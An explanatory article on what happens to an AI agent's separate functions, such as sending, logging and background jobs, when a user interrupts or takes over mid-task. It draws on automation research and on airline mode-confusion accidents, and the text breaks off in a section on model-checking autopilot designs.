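# Dividing control between people and AI agents after a mid-task override

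## What is divided when a person overrides an AI agent?

A software agent is an AI system that pursues a task over many steps by acting on a computer, for example through a browser or a terminal. People who use one sometimes step in before it finishes, because it has made a mistake or they have changed their minds. Some of the agent's work may then continue, some may stop, and some becomes the person's job. Engineers faced the same problem long before AI agents existed, when they had to decide what an autopilot should keep doing once the pilot takes hold of the controls.

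Suppose a small company asks an agent to send 200 invoices. The agent has sent 80 of them when the user notices a wrong tax rate and presses stop. At that moment, the agent was reading the company's accounts, choosing the next invoice, filling it in, sending it, and checking that no customer got the same invoice twice. It was also keeping a log, holding the login credentials for the accounting system and the company's email, and running background jobs, including one that retries any email that fails to send.

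Each of these eight is a *function*, meaning one separable job within a task, but the user has pressed only one button. The user surely meant to stop the sending, but is much less likely to have meant to stop the log, which is now the quickest way to find out who received a wrong invoice. If the retry job keeps running, invoices with the wrong tax rate can still go out after the agent appears to have stopped.

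### How a software agent works

A language model on its own can only produce text. To make an agent, developers wrap the model in a program that can act on a computer, and the two run in a loop. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes this loop for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The program sends the model a prompt containing the user's request, standing instructions and a list of available tools. The model responds with either a message for the user or a tool call, such as a command to run. The program runs any tool call, adds the result to the end of the prompt and queries the model again. The loop ends when the model responds with a message and no tool call, and control then returns to the user. One user request can lead to hundreds of tool calls.

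The agent might begin the loop for invoice 81 by observing, with a tool call that fetches the customer's record. The model then plans by working out the amount due and picking the next action. The agent acts by making one tool call to fill in the form and another to send it. It observes again when the accounting system's confirmation goes back into the prompt. At three tool calls per invoice, the first 80 invoices have taken 240 calls.

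What a stop interrupts depends on when it arrives in the agent's loop. If the model is still composing its next request, nothing outside the program has changed yet. If a tool call is already running, such as one that sends an email, the mail server may already have the message, and cancelling the call at the agent's end won't bring it back. After an interruption, Codex adds a note to the model's prompt saying that any aborted commands "may have partially executed" and that the model should check the current state before trying again. The wording appears in *Preserve background terminals on interrupt and rename cleanup command to /stop* (friel-openai, 2026), a change to the Codex source code.

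### Interruption, takeover and handback

An *override* is any action by which a person cancels or replaces what the automation is doing. Pressing stop is an override, and so is turning the steering wheel of a car that was steering itself. In *On the Regulatory Potential of User Interfaces for AI Agent Governance*, Feng, Kim and colleagues (2025) examined the interfaces of 22 agent systems and distinguished two ways for the user to regain control. In an *interruption*, the person pauses, stops or redirects the agent without doing the work. In a *takeover*, the person does some or all of the task directly, for example by typing into the browser window the agent was using.

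The user who presses stop at invoice 80 has interrupted the agent. If the user then corrects invoice 81 by hand and sends it, that is a takeover. Telling the agent to continue with the other 119 is a *handback*, the return of control from the person to the automation. Feng and colleagues point out that, besides providing the controls, someone has to design what happens to actions in progress. The agent could abort at once or finish the current step, and it may also need a safe way to roll back its latest actions.

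Even interruptions can differ greatly from one another. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works*, a guide to the company's coding agent, describes two ways to redirect the agent mid-task. Pressing Esc cancels the running tool call, and the agent waits. Typing a correction and pressing Enter lets the running tool calls finish before the model reads the correction. If the running call sends invoice 81, typing "wrong tax rate" and pressing Enter won't stop the invoice from being sent.

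Anthropic's *Interactive mode*, the reference page for the same tool, explains that when a user presses Esc, any message they had already queued goes to the agent right after the interruption. If the user had queued "then email the accountant a summary" a few minutes earlier, Esc would end the invoicing and the agent would start on the summary.

Authority and responsibility are easy to confuse. *Authority* is the power to decide or carry out a function at a given moment. *Responsibility* is being answerable for how a function turns out, whoever carries it out. While the agent was sending invoices, it had authority over the sending, but the company was answerable to its customers for all 80 invoices and will have to apologise and issue corrections. An override can transfer authority instantly, but it may not transfer any responsibility.

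Users rarely specify any of this in advance. Mirsky, Sreedharan and colleagues (*Open Challenges and Opportunities in Human-Agent Systems*, 2026) observe that people tend to be far more explicit about the outcome they want than about who holds authority during the task. They add that connecting agents to tools does not establish who is responsible for a subtask. The user in the example asked for 200 invoices, but nobody said who would decide the tax rate or who would check it.

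### Three things that can happen to a function

After an override, a function can stay with the agent, pass to the person, or become a *suspended function*, which neither performs until someone restarts it. In the invoice example, the agent might keep the log, the user might take over finding the right tax rate, and the sending might be suspended. This is only an illustration, since a full allocation has to wait for the evidence. An override is a *partial override* when at least one function stays automated. Most overrides of software agents are probably partial, whether or not anyone planned it, because a log or a background job usually keeps running.

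Suspension is the easiest of these outcomes to miss. Someone who has just taken over a task may feel in charge of all of it, including parts they never knew about. If the user starts sending corrected invoices by hand, the agent's check for duplicates may not run on them. Nobody decided to drop the check, and the user may not know it existed.

Background jobs show how much the outcome of an interruption depends on choices the user never sees. Until March 2026, the key press that interrupts Codex also ended any commands it had running in the background. friel-openai changed this to keep those commands running, on the grounds that ending them surprised programmers who had, say, a test server running. Stopping them now takes a separate command, `/stop`.

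Other tools also separate interrupting an agent from stopping its background work. OpenAI's *Codex App Server*, the documentation for developers who build Codex into their own products, lists interrupting the agent and stopping its background terminals as two separate requests. Anthropic's Claude Code has a key combination just for ending background subagents, which are helper agents working on delegated parts of a task, and the user has to press it twice within three seconds. xAI's *Keyboard Shortcuts* lists a dedicated key for killing a background task. There are exceptions. Anthropic notes that in Claude Code, a background command started by a foreground subagent ends when the subagent's run does, including when the user interrupts the subagent.

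Leaving background jobs alone is a sensible default for a programmer with a test server, but a bad one for a user whose retry job keeps mailing out wrong invoices. A single rule for "background jobs" seems unlikely to suit both, which is a reason to divide control function by function.

### The four stages of a task

Eight functions are a lot to keep track of, and a different agent would have a different eight. A common way to group them comes from Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*. Their model has four stages, which follow roughly the order in which a person handles information:

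- *Information acquisition* is sensing and gathering data.
- *Information analysis* is working out what the data mean, including inference and prediction.
- *Decision selection* is choosing among the possible actions.
- *Action implementation* is carrying out the choice.

Parasuraman and colleagues built the model to help designers choose which functions to automate and how far. A system can have a lot of automation at one stage and little at another. For example, an air traffic display that gathers radar data and predicts conflicts, but leaves every instruction to the controller, has a lot in the first two stages and almost none in the last two. The same four stages are still used for AI agents. Mirsky and colleagues note that decision authority can vary across them, and describe a user who lets an agent gather information but expects to keep control of the consequential decisions.

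The invoice agent's functions sort as follows.

| Function | Stage | What pressing stop leaves open |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reading the accounts | Information acquisition | Whether the agent can go on reading while the user looks for the error |
| Checking for duplicates | Information analysis | Whether the check covers invoices that the user sends by hand |
| Choosing the next invoice | Decision selection | Whether the agent still has its place in the list |
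| Filling in the invoice | Information analysis (working out the tax) and action implementation (entering it) | Whether a half-filled invoice 81 stays as a draft |
| Sending the invoice | Action implementation | Whether an email already on its way will arrive |
| Keeping a log | Information acquisition | Whether the user's own corrections go into the log |
| Holding login credentials | None; reading and sending both depend on it | Whether the agent can still get into the accounts and the email |
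| Running background jobs | Depends on the job; the retry job is action implementation | Whether failed emails still go out again |

Separating the stages is useful because the mistake and the damage occurred at different ones. The agent either read an outdated tax rate (acquisition) or applied the wrong rate (analysis), and the damage came when it sent the invoices (implementation). Pausing the invoices limits the damage but doesn't fix the mistake. If the user only retypes the tax on invoice 81 and hands control back, invoice 82 will probably have the same error.

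The stages don't fit perfectly. Login credentials don't belong to any stage, though whoever holds them can act at several. In agents built on language models, a single query to the model both does the analysis and selects the action, so switching off one and keeping the other is harder than in a system with a separate module for each.

The line between deciding and acting is much easier to draw, because every action has to go through a tool call that the surrounding program can block. Claude Code's permission settings, as Anthropic describes them, divide the work at about this point. In plan mode, the agent explores the files and proposes a plan but doesn't edit the source code. In manual mode, it asks before it edits a file or runs a shell command, so the agent still implements the action but the person makes the final decision. Users choose these settings in advance or switch them during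 a session, which is different from pressing stop, but the settings show that software can remove an agent's authority over one stage without removing its authority over the others.

### Why so much of the evidence comes from cars and aircraft

Aviation has treated automation as a set of separate functions for decades. The FAA's *Automation* (2003), a chapter of the US aviation regulator's human factors standard, defines automation as "the independent accomplishment of a function by a device or system" where a human used to do it. On an ordinary flight, a pilot may control the plane's lateral path during the climb and leave the vertical path to the automation, then hand over both for the cruise and take one back for the descent. Many cars let drivers divide speed and steering in a similar way.

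Vehicles are also convenient to study. A researcher can put a volunteer in a simulator, switch off the automation at a known second and record how the volunteer uses the wheel and pedals. Accidents and near misses provide more cases, often with recorded data. Experiments on people who interrupt software agents are fewer and much more recent.

The main difference is that a moving vehicle needs constant steering. At 100 kilometres an hour, a car covers about 28 metres each second. Either the automation or the driver can steer, but steering can't stop for a minute while the driver thinks. Bainbridge (1983) distinguished two skills that operators need when they take over from automated industrial systems: manual skill to stabilise the process and cognitive skill to diagnose the fault. A driver may have to do both at once.

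The user with the invoices mostly has to diagnose the problem. The 120 unsent invoices will be the same in an hour, and much software work can wait in this way. Suspending steering would be a disaster, but suspending a function such as sending is often the safest option.

Some software work can't wait, however. The retry job runs on its own schedule, and some of the 80 customers may pay the wrong amount while the user is still reading the log. An agent that is trading shares, or halfway through moving a live database, is more like the car than the pile of invoices. Findings about how fast people can take control should therefore matter most for such software. But even a user with plenty of time can be mistaken about what automation such as a retry job is still doing.

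## How have designers decided which functions to automate?

Designers usually divide the work before anyone starts it. In 1951, ten American researchers looked for a general way to do this in air traffic control. Their report, edited by the psychologist Paul Fitts, listed 11 things that either people or machines did better. Most later work starts from that list. De Winter and Dodou (2011) reprint and defend it in *Why the Fitts list has persisted throughout the history of function allocation*.

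| People did better at | Machines did better at |
| --- | --- |
| Detecting faint light or sound | Responding quickly, and applying great force smoothly and precisely |
| Perceiving patterns of light or sound | Repetitive, routine tasks |
| Improvising and using flexible procedures | Storing information briefly, then erasing it completely |
| Storing large amounts of information for a long time and recalling the relevant part | Deductive reasoning, including calculation |
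| Reasoning inductively | Doing many different things at once |
| Exercising judgment | |

Designers who followed the list literally would automate whatever the machine does better and leave the rest to the person. For the 200 invoices, the agent would do the arithmetic, form filling and sending. The user would decide whether a tax rate looks odd for a particular customer, because that takes judgment. The user would also keep the log, because in 1951 people were still better than machines at storing large amounts of information for years.

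Fitts and his colleagues expected their list to become outdated, and wrote that nobody could foresee what future machines would do. Agents built on language models now improvise and reason inductively too, so a designer who compared abilities would give the user very few functions. The agent in the example could carry out all eight functions, so any reason to give one to the user has to be something other than ability, such as who will answer for a mistake.

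### Levels of automation

Fitts's list assigns each function wholly to one side. While working on remote-controlled underwater vehicles, where the operator and the computer often have to split a single job, Sheridan and Verplank proposed ten levels of automation in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (1978). Later writers usually condense each level to one line. Here are the levels applied to invoice 81.

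| Level | What the computer does | Invoice 81 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Nothing | The user works out the tax, fills in the invoice and sends it |
| 2 to 4 | Suggests many options, ranks them, or recommends one | The agent proposes a tax rate, and the user does the rest |
| 5 | Acts if the person approves | The agent prepares the invoice and waits for the user to approve it |
| 6 | Acts unless the person objects within a set time | The agent sends the invoice after 30 seconds unless the user cancels |
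| 7 to 9 | Acts, and may tell the person afterwards | The agent sends the invoice, and the user might read about it later |
| 10 | Acts without involving the person at all | The agent sends the invoice, and the user hears nothing |

If the user isn't paying attention, the invoice waits at level 5 but goes out at level 6. From level 7 upwards, it goes out before the user can stop it, so the user can only prevent later mistakes.

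A single automation level describes an agent poorly after an override, though. After the user presses stop, sending might be at level 1 while the retry job continues at level 10. Parasuraman and colleagues' four stages, from acquiring information to acting on it, partly solve this by letting a designer set a separate level for each stage.

Greg Jamieson and Gyrd Skraaning, who study automation in nuclear control rooms, are the most persistent critics of the levels-of-automation scale. Their paper *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design* cites a US aviation working group on several airlines that had adopted policies with rigid levels and later dropped them. Pilots switch the autopilot, the autothrottle and other features on and off independently, so the combinations don't form a sequence of levels. The revised policies let pilots choose whatever combination suited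 the situation. Jamieson also describes a 2014 workshop on automating oil drilling where a speaker asked whether anyone in the room found the levels useful, and nobody said yes.

### Does automation just remove part of the job?

Dekker and Woods (2002) argue in *MABA-MABA or Abracadabra* that automation transforms what people do and forces them to adapt their skills and routines. (MABA-MABA stands for "men are better at, machines are better at", a nickname for lists like Fitts's.) They therefore reject the assumption behind both lists and levels, that a designer can take a function away from a person without changing the rest of that person's work. They think asking who does what is the wrong place to start, and would rather ask of people and automation, "How do we make them get along together?"

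A user who types 200 invoices by hand sees the tax rate on each one and has 200 chances to notice that it is wrong. Giving the typing to an agent removes those chances along with the work. The user must now check the output of an agent that can quickly repeat one error across many invoices. If the user takes the typing back at invoice 81, someone also has to find out what the agent did to the first 80.

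De Winter and Dodou reply to the critics that theories about teamwork between people and machines give a broad view of what matters but no explicit answer about whether to automate a particular function, and that these theories are hard to prove wrong. De Winter and Dodou add that Fitts's report had already raised many of the critics' worries. It warned that pilots who relied on an autopilot could lose manual skill, and that people needed active roles to stay alert. It also urged "great caution" in assuming that people could monitor complex machines and take over when the machines broke down. Parasuraman and colleagues, who later defended function allocation, opened their account of the four stages by stating that automation changes human activity and can impose new coordination demands.

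De Winter and Dodou's reply defends Fitts better than it defends his list. They treat the list as a scientific theory that explains which functions people have already automated, and they say it isn't meant to guide engineering decisions. Fitts himself wrote in 1962 that he had fallen into a trap by making a list at all. But whoever programs a stop button has to decide whether the retry job keeps running, and advice about how people and automation can get along together won't settle that. Despite the criticism, designers still have to divide the work, and they need evidence about how people perform under different divisions.

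### What happens when the automation fails

Much of that evidence concerns people who are *out of the loop*. Kaber and Endsley, in *Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problems and the Use of Intermediate Levels of Automation*, apply the term to people who supervise or monitor automation, including those who decide whether to intervene, watch for a critical event, or accept or reject a computer's actions. People who use software agents ordinarily do all of these things. People who are out of the loop may lose *situation awareness*, roughly, knowing what is going on in a system and what it is likely to do next.

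In one of the central experiments, published by Endsley and Kiris in 1995, participants had less situation awareness as the automation did more, and they did worse when they had to do the task by hand again. Intermediate levels of automation gave the best results, which encouraged designers to keep people partly involved. But in Endsley and Kaber's *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999), higher levels went with better situation awareness and almost no change in how well people coped after a failure.

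A 2014 meta-analysis combined 18 experiments to look for a pattern. Three of its four authors and another researcher later summarised and defended it in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* (Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues). "DOA" is the *degree of automation*, which rises when automation takes over more of a stage or extends to a later one. The lumberjack effect, named after the idea that taller trees fall harder, is the prediction that more automation helps while everything works but makes things worse when the automation fails.

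For each experiment, the team ranked the conditions by degree of automation and again by outcome, then compared the two orders using Kendall's tau, which is +1 if the orders match and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. It measures how consistently more automation went with better or worse results, but not how large the differences were. The average was +0.51 for routine performance, −0.34 for performance when people had to return to manual work, and −0.29 for situation awareness.

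The trade-off was steepest in six experiments that compared automation that only gathers and analyses information with automation that also helps choose or carry out the action. The average was +0.68 for routine performance and −0.90 for the return to manual work. If this holds for software agents, a user whose agent only flags unusual tax rates should be better prepared to take over than one whose agent also decides and sends. However, the −0.90 is weakly supported, because only two of the six experiments measured the return to manual work, and two of the meta-analysis's authors had worked on both experiments.

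In these failures, participants had to take over because the automation had broken down, whereas a user who overrides an agent has usually already noticed something wrong. That could make the user better prepared, although noticing one wrong tax rate doesn't show how many invoices have it.

### A challenge from nuclear control rooms

Jamieson and Skraaning object that most of the evidence comes from students. Only four of the 18 experiments had other participants, and in one of those four, military personnel did a task outside their expertise. Airline pilots did better in routine work with more automation, while air traffic controllers showed no effect on any measure. Jamieson and Skraaning accept that the trade-off may hold for simple laboratory tasks but see little evidence of it in complex work.

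In *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (2020), Jamieson and Skraaning then tested the lumberjack prediction with licensed operating crews in a full-scope simulator of a nuclear power plant. The crews carried out realistic procedures by hand and with three increasing degrees of computer support. Their situation awareness rose as the computer did more, the opposite of the prediction. The expected effects on workload and on performance during failures did not appear.

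Wickens and colleagues raise five objections:

- The failure was a valve in the plant that would not close. The software that supported the crews kept working, so the experiment did not test what happens when the automation itself fails.
- The awareness questions asked which measurements were important, and a crew member could answer them from general knowledge without knowing whether a valve was open.
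- Eight crews may have been too few to detect a difference.
- The experiment had no measure of routine performance, which is half of the supposed trade-off.
- The crews' own ratings of out-of-the-loop problems did follow the lumberjack prediction.

The objection about the valve matters most for software agents. If the accounting system crashes and the agent is still helping the user sort things out, this resembles the nuclear experiment, and more automation might well help. If the agent has been applying the wrong tax rate, the automation itself is at fault, and the nuclear result barely applies. Most people who use an agent also have far less training in the automation they supervise than nuclear operators do, so the student experiments may reflect their situation better than Jamieson and Skraaning's criticism suggests.

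Wickens and colleagues call the effect's relevance to complex workplaces an open issue, but not all researchers repeat that caution. Johnson (2025), for example, still presents the trade-off as clear when writing about human-centred industrial systems.

### Twelve pilots and one decision

An experiment on pilots comes closer to a partial override, because it changed only who made one decision. In *Task partitioning effects in semi-automated human–machine system performance*, Hancock (2013) had twelve pilots in a flight simulator follow a flight path, correct warning lights and gauges, and deal with targets on the ground, all at the same time.

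Hancock automated only the targeting. In the manual condition, pilots found each target, identified its shape and fired the matching weapon. Under partial automation, the computer found and identified the target, but the pilot controlled the firing. Under full automation, the computer did all three, though pilots had to watch it and report afterwards how many targets it had correctly destroyed. Each pilot flew five trials. Trials 1, 3 and 5 were manual and lasted four minutes each. Trials 2 and 4 used the two forms of automation, in varying order, and lasted six minutes each. To check that pilots were paying attention, Hancock made the computer choose the wrong weapon for the last target in each automated trial.

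Pilots followed the flight path most accurately with full automation, less accurately with partial automation and least accurately in the manual condition. But they responded to the lights and gauges faster with partial automation, taking 3.28 seconds on average compared with 3.81 with full automation. Neither response time differed reliably from that in the manual condition.

Hancock's explanation is based on where the pilots had to look. Under partial automation, no weapon could fire without the pilot's consent, so pilots could safely look away from the target area to check the gauges. Under full automation, the computer might fire at any moment, so pilots who had to verify its choices kept their attention near the targets and checked the gauges later. Keeping the final decision gave pilots an extra task but may have made the job overall easier to organise.

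Hancock concludes that pilots should keep control over weapons release, but the results support this only modestly, since full automation produced the most accurate flying. The experiment also can't rank the two arrangements in general, because it had only twelve pilots, short trials and near-perfect targeting scores. It does provide strong evidence that reassigning one decision can affect how well someone does the surrounding tasks. A designer who gives users back control only over sending should therefore check whether they still notice everything else.

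### Responsibility without authority

Under full automation, Hancock's pilots were responsible for checking shots that they did not control. This is an *authority-responsibility mismatch*, in which one party acts and another answers for the result. Bainbridge described a similar arrangement in industrial plants, where designers automated normal operation and left the operator responsible for abnormal conditions.

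A mismatch between who acts and who is responsible creates monitoring work. The responsible person has to see the action, know enough to judge it, and be able to intervene before it does harm. Hancock points to earlier research in which fully automating a task turned it into a monitoring task instead of removing it from the person's workload, and people are not good at monitoring for long periods.

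He expected the mismatch to feel more demanding as well, because earlier work had linked stress to being responsible for something one cannot control. But the pilots' workload ratings did not differ significantly between the conditions, and their mood did not change significantly from before to after the session. Hancock suggests that the trials were too short or that the pilots found the tasks too easy. The uneven trial lengths could also have hidden a difference. The slower responses to lights and gauges suggest that monitoring burdened the pilots even though they didn't report feeling it.

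The company with the invoices had this mismatch from the start. To monitor the agent properly, the user would have had to open each invoice and compare its tax rate with the correct one, which is much of the work the agent was meant to save. Many users would check a few invoices and hope the rest were right.

An override can remove one mismatch between authority and responsibility but leave another. If the user takes over sending invoices, authority over new invoices returns to the people responsible for them. But the retry job may still have authority to send the old ones, for which the company is also responsible. This mismatch is harder to manage than the original because the user may believe there is no automation left to monitor.

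### Dividing work that has already started

Most of these methods were made for a fixed division of functions. De Winter and Dodou acknowledge that critics have long faulted Fitts's list for ignoring *dynamic allocation*, in which a function can move between person and computer during the work. *What to Automate* (2013) attributes many of automation's safety and performance problems to designers fixing its type and level in advance. Later models include switching, for example when the operator's workload gets too high. These switches follow a rule that a designer worked out beforehand, but a user who presses stop has only concluded that something is wrong.

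The experiments also leave out mid-task overrides. Hancock's pilots switched between manual and automated targeting several times, but only between trials, and he announced the arrangement in advance. None of them took over while the computer was choosing a weapon. Hancock notes that taking or giving up manual control carries "hand-over" costs, but scores averaged over a four-minute or six-minute trial are a poor measure of the first few seconds after a switch, when those costs should be highest.

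Even a sensible allocation can depend on what has already happened in the task. For example, an agent that keeps the duplicate check has to learn which invoices the user sent by hand. The user also needs to catch up. Fitts's report noted that an air traffic controller could not decide intelligently in an emergency without having understood the traffic for a short time beforehand. The user at invoice 80 may have spent the last ten minutes in another window, and has to work out which of the agent's functions are still running before choosing which to take over.

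## What has cockpit research found about mode confusion?

Since the 1980s, airline pilots have had the same problem as a user who has just stopped an agent and isn't sure what it is still doing. Cockpit automation has *modes*, which determine what it does and how it responds to input. *Autoflight Audit* (Rosenkrans, 2008) cites a Boeing estimate that a typical airliner has about 25 modes for controlling thrust, direction and altitude. *Mode confusion* is a mistaken belief about which mode is active or what that mode does, so even a pilot who reads the mode display correctly can be confused.

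### How a mode error arises

A mode error is an action that would be right in the mode the person believes is active but is wrong in the actual one. Sarter and Woods (1993), in *Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application*, give the example of an airliner whose pilots enter a descent as either a vertical speed or an angle, using the same display for both. On that display, 2,500 feet per minute looks almost the same as 2.5 degrees. At 140 knots, a 2.5-degree descent loses only about 600 feet per minute, so a pilot who tries to enter that angle while the display is set to vertical speed will descend about four times as fast as intended.

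Mode confusion can be fatal. Rosenkrans quotes the investigators of a 1992 Airbus A320 crash in France, who attributed the plane's abnormally fast descent to the crew's mistaken belief that a different vertical mode was active.

In the invoice example, sending corrected invoices by hand makes sense if pressing stop ended all of the agent's emails. But if the retry job is still running, some customers will get the corrected invoice and then the wrong one. Whether the user's action is a mistake depends only on the state of the automation.

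### Mode changes that nobody asked for

Psychologists first studied mode errors in devices such as word processors, which changed mode only when the user did something. Cockpit automation also changes mode by itself, usually because the plane has reached a target or is nearing a safety limit. For example, a pilot can tell the autopilot to climb at a fixed rate. If the plane can't keep a safe airspeed at that rate, the system switches to a mode that protects the airspeed, and the rate of climb may change dramatically without any input from the crew.

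Some mode changes are side effects of a command for something else. Before a 1990 crash at Bangalore, a pilot selected a lower altitude when the plane was within 200 feet of the altitude selected earlier. According to Sarter and Woods, this activated a mode that set the engines to idle and ignored the altitude limits in the flight plan. The crew discovered this ten seconds before impact. In a less serious case from 2007, described by Rosenkrans, a first officer cleaning the cockpit controls with a wet wipe knocked the autopilot out of the mode that held the plane's altitude. The crew noticed when an alarm went off, with the plane about 250 feet too high.

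Pilots who press a button have a reason to check what happened next, but nothing prompts them to check when a mode changes without a command. Rosenkrans cites Boeing research in which pilots missed 30 to 40 per cent of mode changes, even though the display draws a green box around each new mode. He also describes a 1995 simulator experiment in which researchers triggered uncommanded mode changes. The display showed every change in the normal way, but 11 of 12 pilots strayed significantly from their intended path.

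The retry job raises the same difficulty, because the user's last action is no guide to when it will run.

### What pilots knew about their own automation

Sarter and Woods studied pilots who used the *flight management system*, the computer that plans an airliner's route and can fly most of it. They sent a survey to 887 Boeing 737-300 pilots at one airline, and 135 replied. Their ratings were similar to those in an earlier survey of Boeing 757 pilots. In that earlier survey, about 55 per cent of those with over a year's experience said the automation still surprised them. About 20 per cent said there were modes or features they didn't understand.

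The 737 pilots also described particular incidents. Thirty-eight reports concerned how the computer calculates and flies a descent, and 28 concerned mode changes that the pilot hadn't commanded. Three pilots said that after a partial failure they couldn't tell which parts of the system were still active. The survey's response rate was 15 per cent, and pilots who had experienced problems may have been more likely to reply. The counts are therefore better evidence that these problems exist than of how common they are.

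Another 54 reports were about entering data. The airline was using three slightly different versions of the software, and an entry that worked in one plane could fail in another. Software agents can cause the same problem, and they change far more often than airliners do. When OpenAI stopped Codex's interrupt key from ending background commands, what experienced users knew about that key became wrong as soon as they updated.

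Sarter and Woods recruited 20 airline pilots. Fourteen had flown computerised cockpits for about 1,000 hours on average, and the other six were finishing their training. Each flew a simulated trip of about an hour from Los Angeles to San Francisco, while the researchers introduced failures and asked questions during quiet periods. Fewer than six pilots had trouble with routine tasks such as changing the route, but the pilots did much worse in unusual situations.

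| What the researchers asked | How the 20 pilots did |
| --- | --- |
| How would you abort a takeoff at 40 knots? | 16 did not mention disconnecting the automatic throttle |
| Which mode indications will appear during takeoff? | 5 expected both of the main ones |
| At what altitude does go-around mode become available during landing? | 5 knew |
| How would you leave approach mode once it has locked on to the runway's signals? | 3 knew all three ways |

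The question about takeoff is the closest to a partial override. To abort, a pilot pulls the thrust levers back and brakes. But below 64 knots the automatic throttle is still set to reach takeoff thrust, and will push the levers forward again unless the pilot disconnects it. Three of the 16 realised they had left out this step when the researchers asked about it directly. Two others said they would hold the levers back by hand, just in case. Sarter and Woods doubt that pilots would do this, since people are unlikely to hold back a lever they don't expect to move. One of the four who gave the right answer was following what he took to be standard procedure and didn't know the reason for it.

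These figures don't measure how often pilots make such mistakes in flight, because the pilots described the aborted takeoff rather than performed it, and the researchers deliberately chose situations that pilots find difficult. But 16 trained pilots described a way of taking over that would have left the automation working against them. Some had also been unaware of the gaps in their knowledge, and one said afterwards, "I never knew that I did not know this."

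The researchers also switched off the signal that guides the plane to the runway. A warning flag appeared on a standby instrument, but on the main display the only sign was that some symbols vanished. Some pilots took several minutes to notice, although they were looking at that display. The suspension of the invoice agent's duplicate check could be just as easy to miss, because nothing new would appear on the screen.

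### Where pilots looked

Sarter, Randall Mumaw and Christopher Wickens later recorded the eye movements of 20 experienced Boeing 747-400 pilots during a one-hour simulated flight, publishing the results in 2007. *What's it doing now?* (Mumaw, 2000) describes the design. Ten captains and ten first officers from two US airlines flew from San Francisco to Los Angeles, dealing with changes to their runway, altitude and speed. At three points, the researchers made the display show a false mode to see if the pilot would notice.

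The pilots looked at basic flight information, such as speed and altitude, much more than at the mode display. They often failed to check that a mode they had selected was active, and often missed automatic mode changes. At other times they looked at the mode display but didn't work out what it meant for the plane. This limits both how much a better display can help and what eye tracking can measure. Mumaw and Billman point out in *Limitations on the use of eye-tracking data to understand operator awareness* that people can look at an indication without understanding it, and can know things they haven't looked at.

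One remedy is to have fewer modes. Rosenkrans describes a Boeing proposal for a future cockpit with only seven, each labeled with what the plane will do, such as "CLIMB". However, *Augmented visualization cues on primary flight display* (2019) cited continued accidents and incidents involving mode confusion as a reason to simplify mode displays.

### Aeroflot 593: part of the autopilot disconnects

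In March 1994, an Airbus A310 was flying from Moscow to Hong Kong at night with the autopilot on. The pilot in charge, Kudrinsky, let his two children take turns in the captain's seat. The Russian Ministry of Transport's *Report on the investigation into the crash of A310-308, registration F-OGQS* (1994) reconstructs what happened next from the flight recorders and simulator tests.

Kudrinsky used a knob on the autopilot to turn the plane while his daughter sat at the controls. He then did the same for his 15-year-old son, but also gave the boy permission to turn the control wheel. While the autopilot was returning the plane to its original course, someone held one or both control wheels a few degrees to the right. When the force reached 11 to 13 kilograms, a safety mechanism disconnected the autopilot from the ailerons, the wing surfaces that make a plane roll.

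The rest of the autopilot stayed on and kept holding the altitude. No light or sound alerted the crew to the change, and the display still showed the earlier mode. The operating manual gave the threshold as 15 to 17 kilograms, which did not help.

The investigators could not determine whether the boy, the co-pilot or both had been holding the wheels. They thought an experienced pilot holding the controls alone would have felt the disconnection. If both were holding them, the co-pilot might have attributed the change in force to the boy.

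Nothing was now keeping the wings level. About half a minute passed before the people in the cockpit were flying the whole plane by hand. The plane banked steeply, stalled, went into a spin and hit a hillside, killing all 75 people on board.

The silent disconnection was one of several causes. Kudrinsky had left his seat without handing control to the co-pilot, and his daughter was distracting him at the critical moment. Aviation Safety Network's *Accident Airbus A310-304 F-OGQS, Wednesday 23 March 1994* also lists a lack of training for this situation and a temporary loss of orientation in the dark. A warning would have given the pilots a reason to act some seconds earlier, though it might not have saved the flight.

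### China Airlines 140: the autopilot stays on

A month later, another Airbus crashed after its crew pushed against an autopilot that did not disengage. The first officer was landing the A300 by hand at Nagoya, Japan, when he accidentally triggered the *go lever*. This lever starts a *go-around*, in which the plane breaks off its landing and climbs away.

Two surfaces on the tail control whether the nose points up or down: the stabiliser and the smaller elevator hinged to the back of it. In the accident, the crew were moving the elevator while the autopilot was moving the stabiliser. Japan's Aircraft Accident Investigation Commission's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (1996) gives the times.

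| Seconds after the go lever | What happened |
| --- | --- |
| 0 | Thrust rises, and the plane soon stops descending |
| 13 | Both autopilots come on, with no clear sign on the voice recording that the crew discussed it |
| 13 to 31 | The stabiliser moves from 5.3 to 12.3 degrees nose-up, close to its limit, while the elevator moves nose-down |
| About 43 | The autopilots go off, but the stabiliser stays where it is |
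| 57 | The captain takes over and the elevator moves close to its nose-down limit |
| 66 | The captain calls out "Go lever", thrust rises sharply and the plane begins a steep climb |
| 86 | Having lost much of its speed, the plane drops its nose and dives |
| 100 | The plane hits the ground |

The 1994 China Airlines crash at Nagoya Airport killed 264 of the 271 people on board. The crew had tried to overpower the autopilot when they needed to take it out of go-around mode. Japanese investigators blamed the design of the flight-control computers as well as crew errors and poor training, according to FlightGlobal's *Japan blames Airbus and China Airlines for 1994 Nagoya Airport*.

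The captain had warned the first officer twice that the plane was in go-around, so the crew had noticed the mode. They probably did not understand what the autopilot would do in that mode when they pushed against it, or did not know how to leave the mode. Many of the pilots in Sarter and Woods's experiment, who flew a different aircraft, had the same kind of gap in their knowledge of approach mode.

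Switching off the autopilots did not reverse their changes to the stabiliser, which stayed near its limit for about 23 more seconds. The captain therefore took over a plane that was already badly out of balance. Someone who takes over from a software agent can likewise inherit settings that the agent changed, even if every part of the agent has stopped.

The two accidents show why it is hard to choose how much force should override an autopilot. A low threshold would have helped the crew at Nagoya but would also make accidental disconnections like Aeroflot's more likely. The crew need to know when they have crossed the threshold, wherever it is set.

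### Finding mismatches by computer

Sarter and Woods found a handful of dangerous misunderstandings by testing 20 pilots in a simulator. Around 2000, Asaf Degani and Michael Heymann, and separately the computer scientist John Rushby, developed ways to search a system's design for such misunderstandings. The analyst writes one model of how the machine behaves and another of how the user believes it behaves. A computer then feeds the same events to both models and looks for points where they differ.

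The Aeroflot autopilot makes a small example. Suppose it has three states:

- *Full*: it controls both roll and altitude.
- *Partial*: it controls altitude only.
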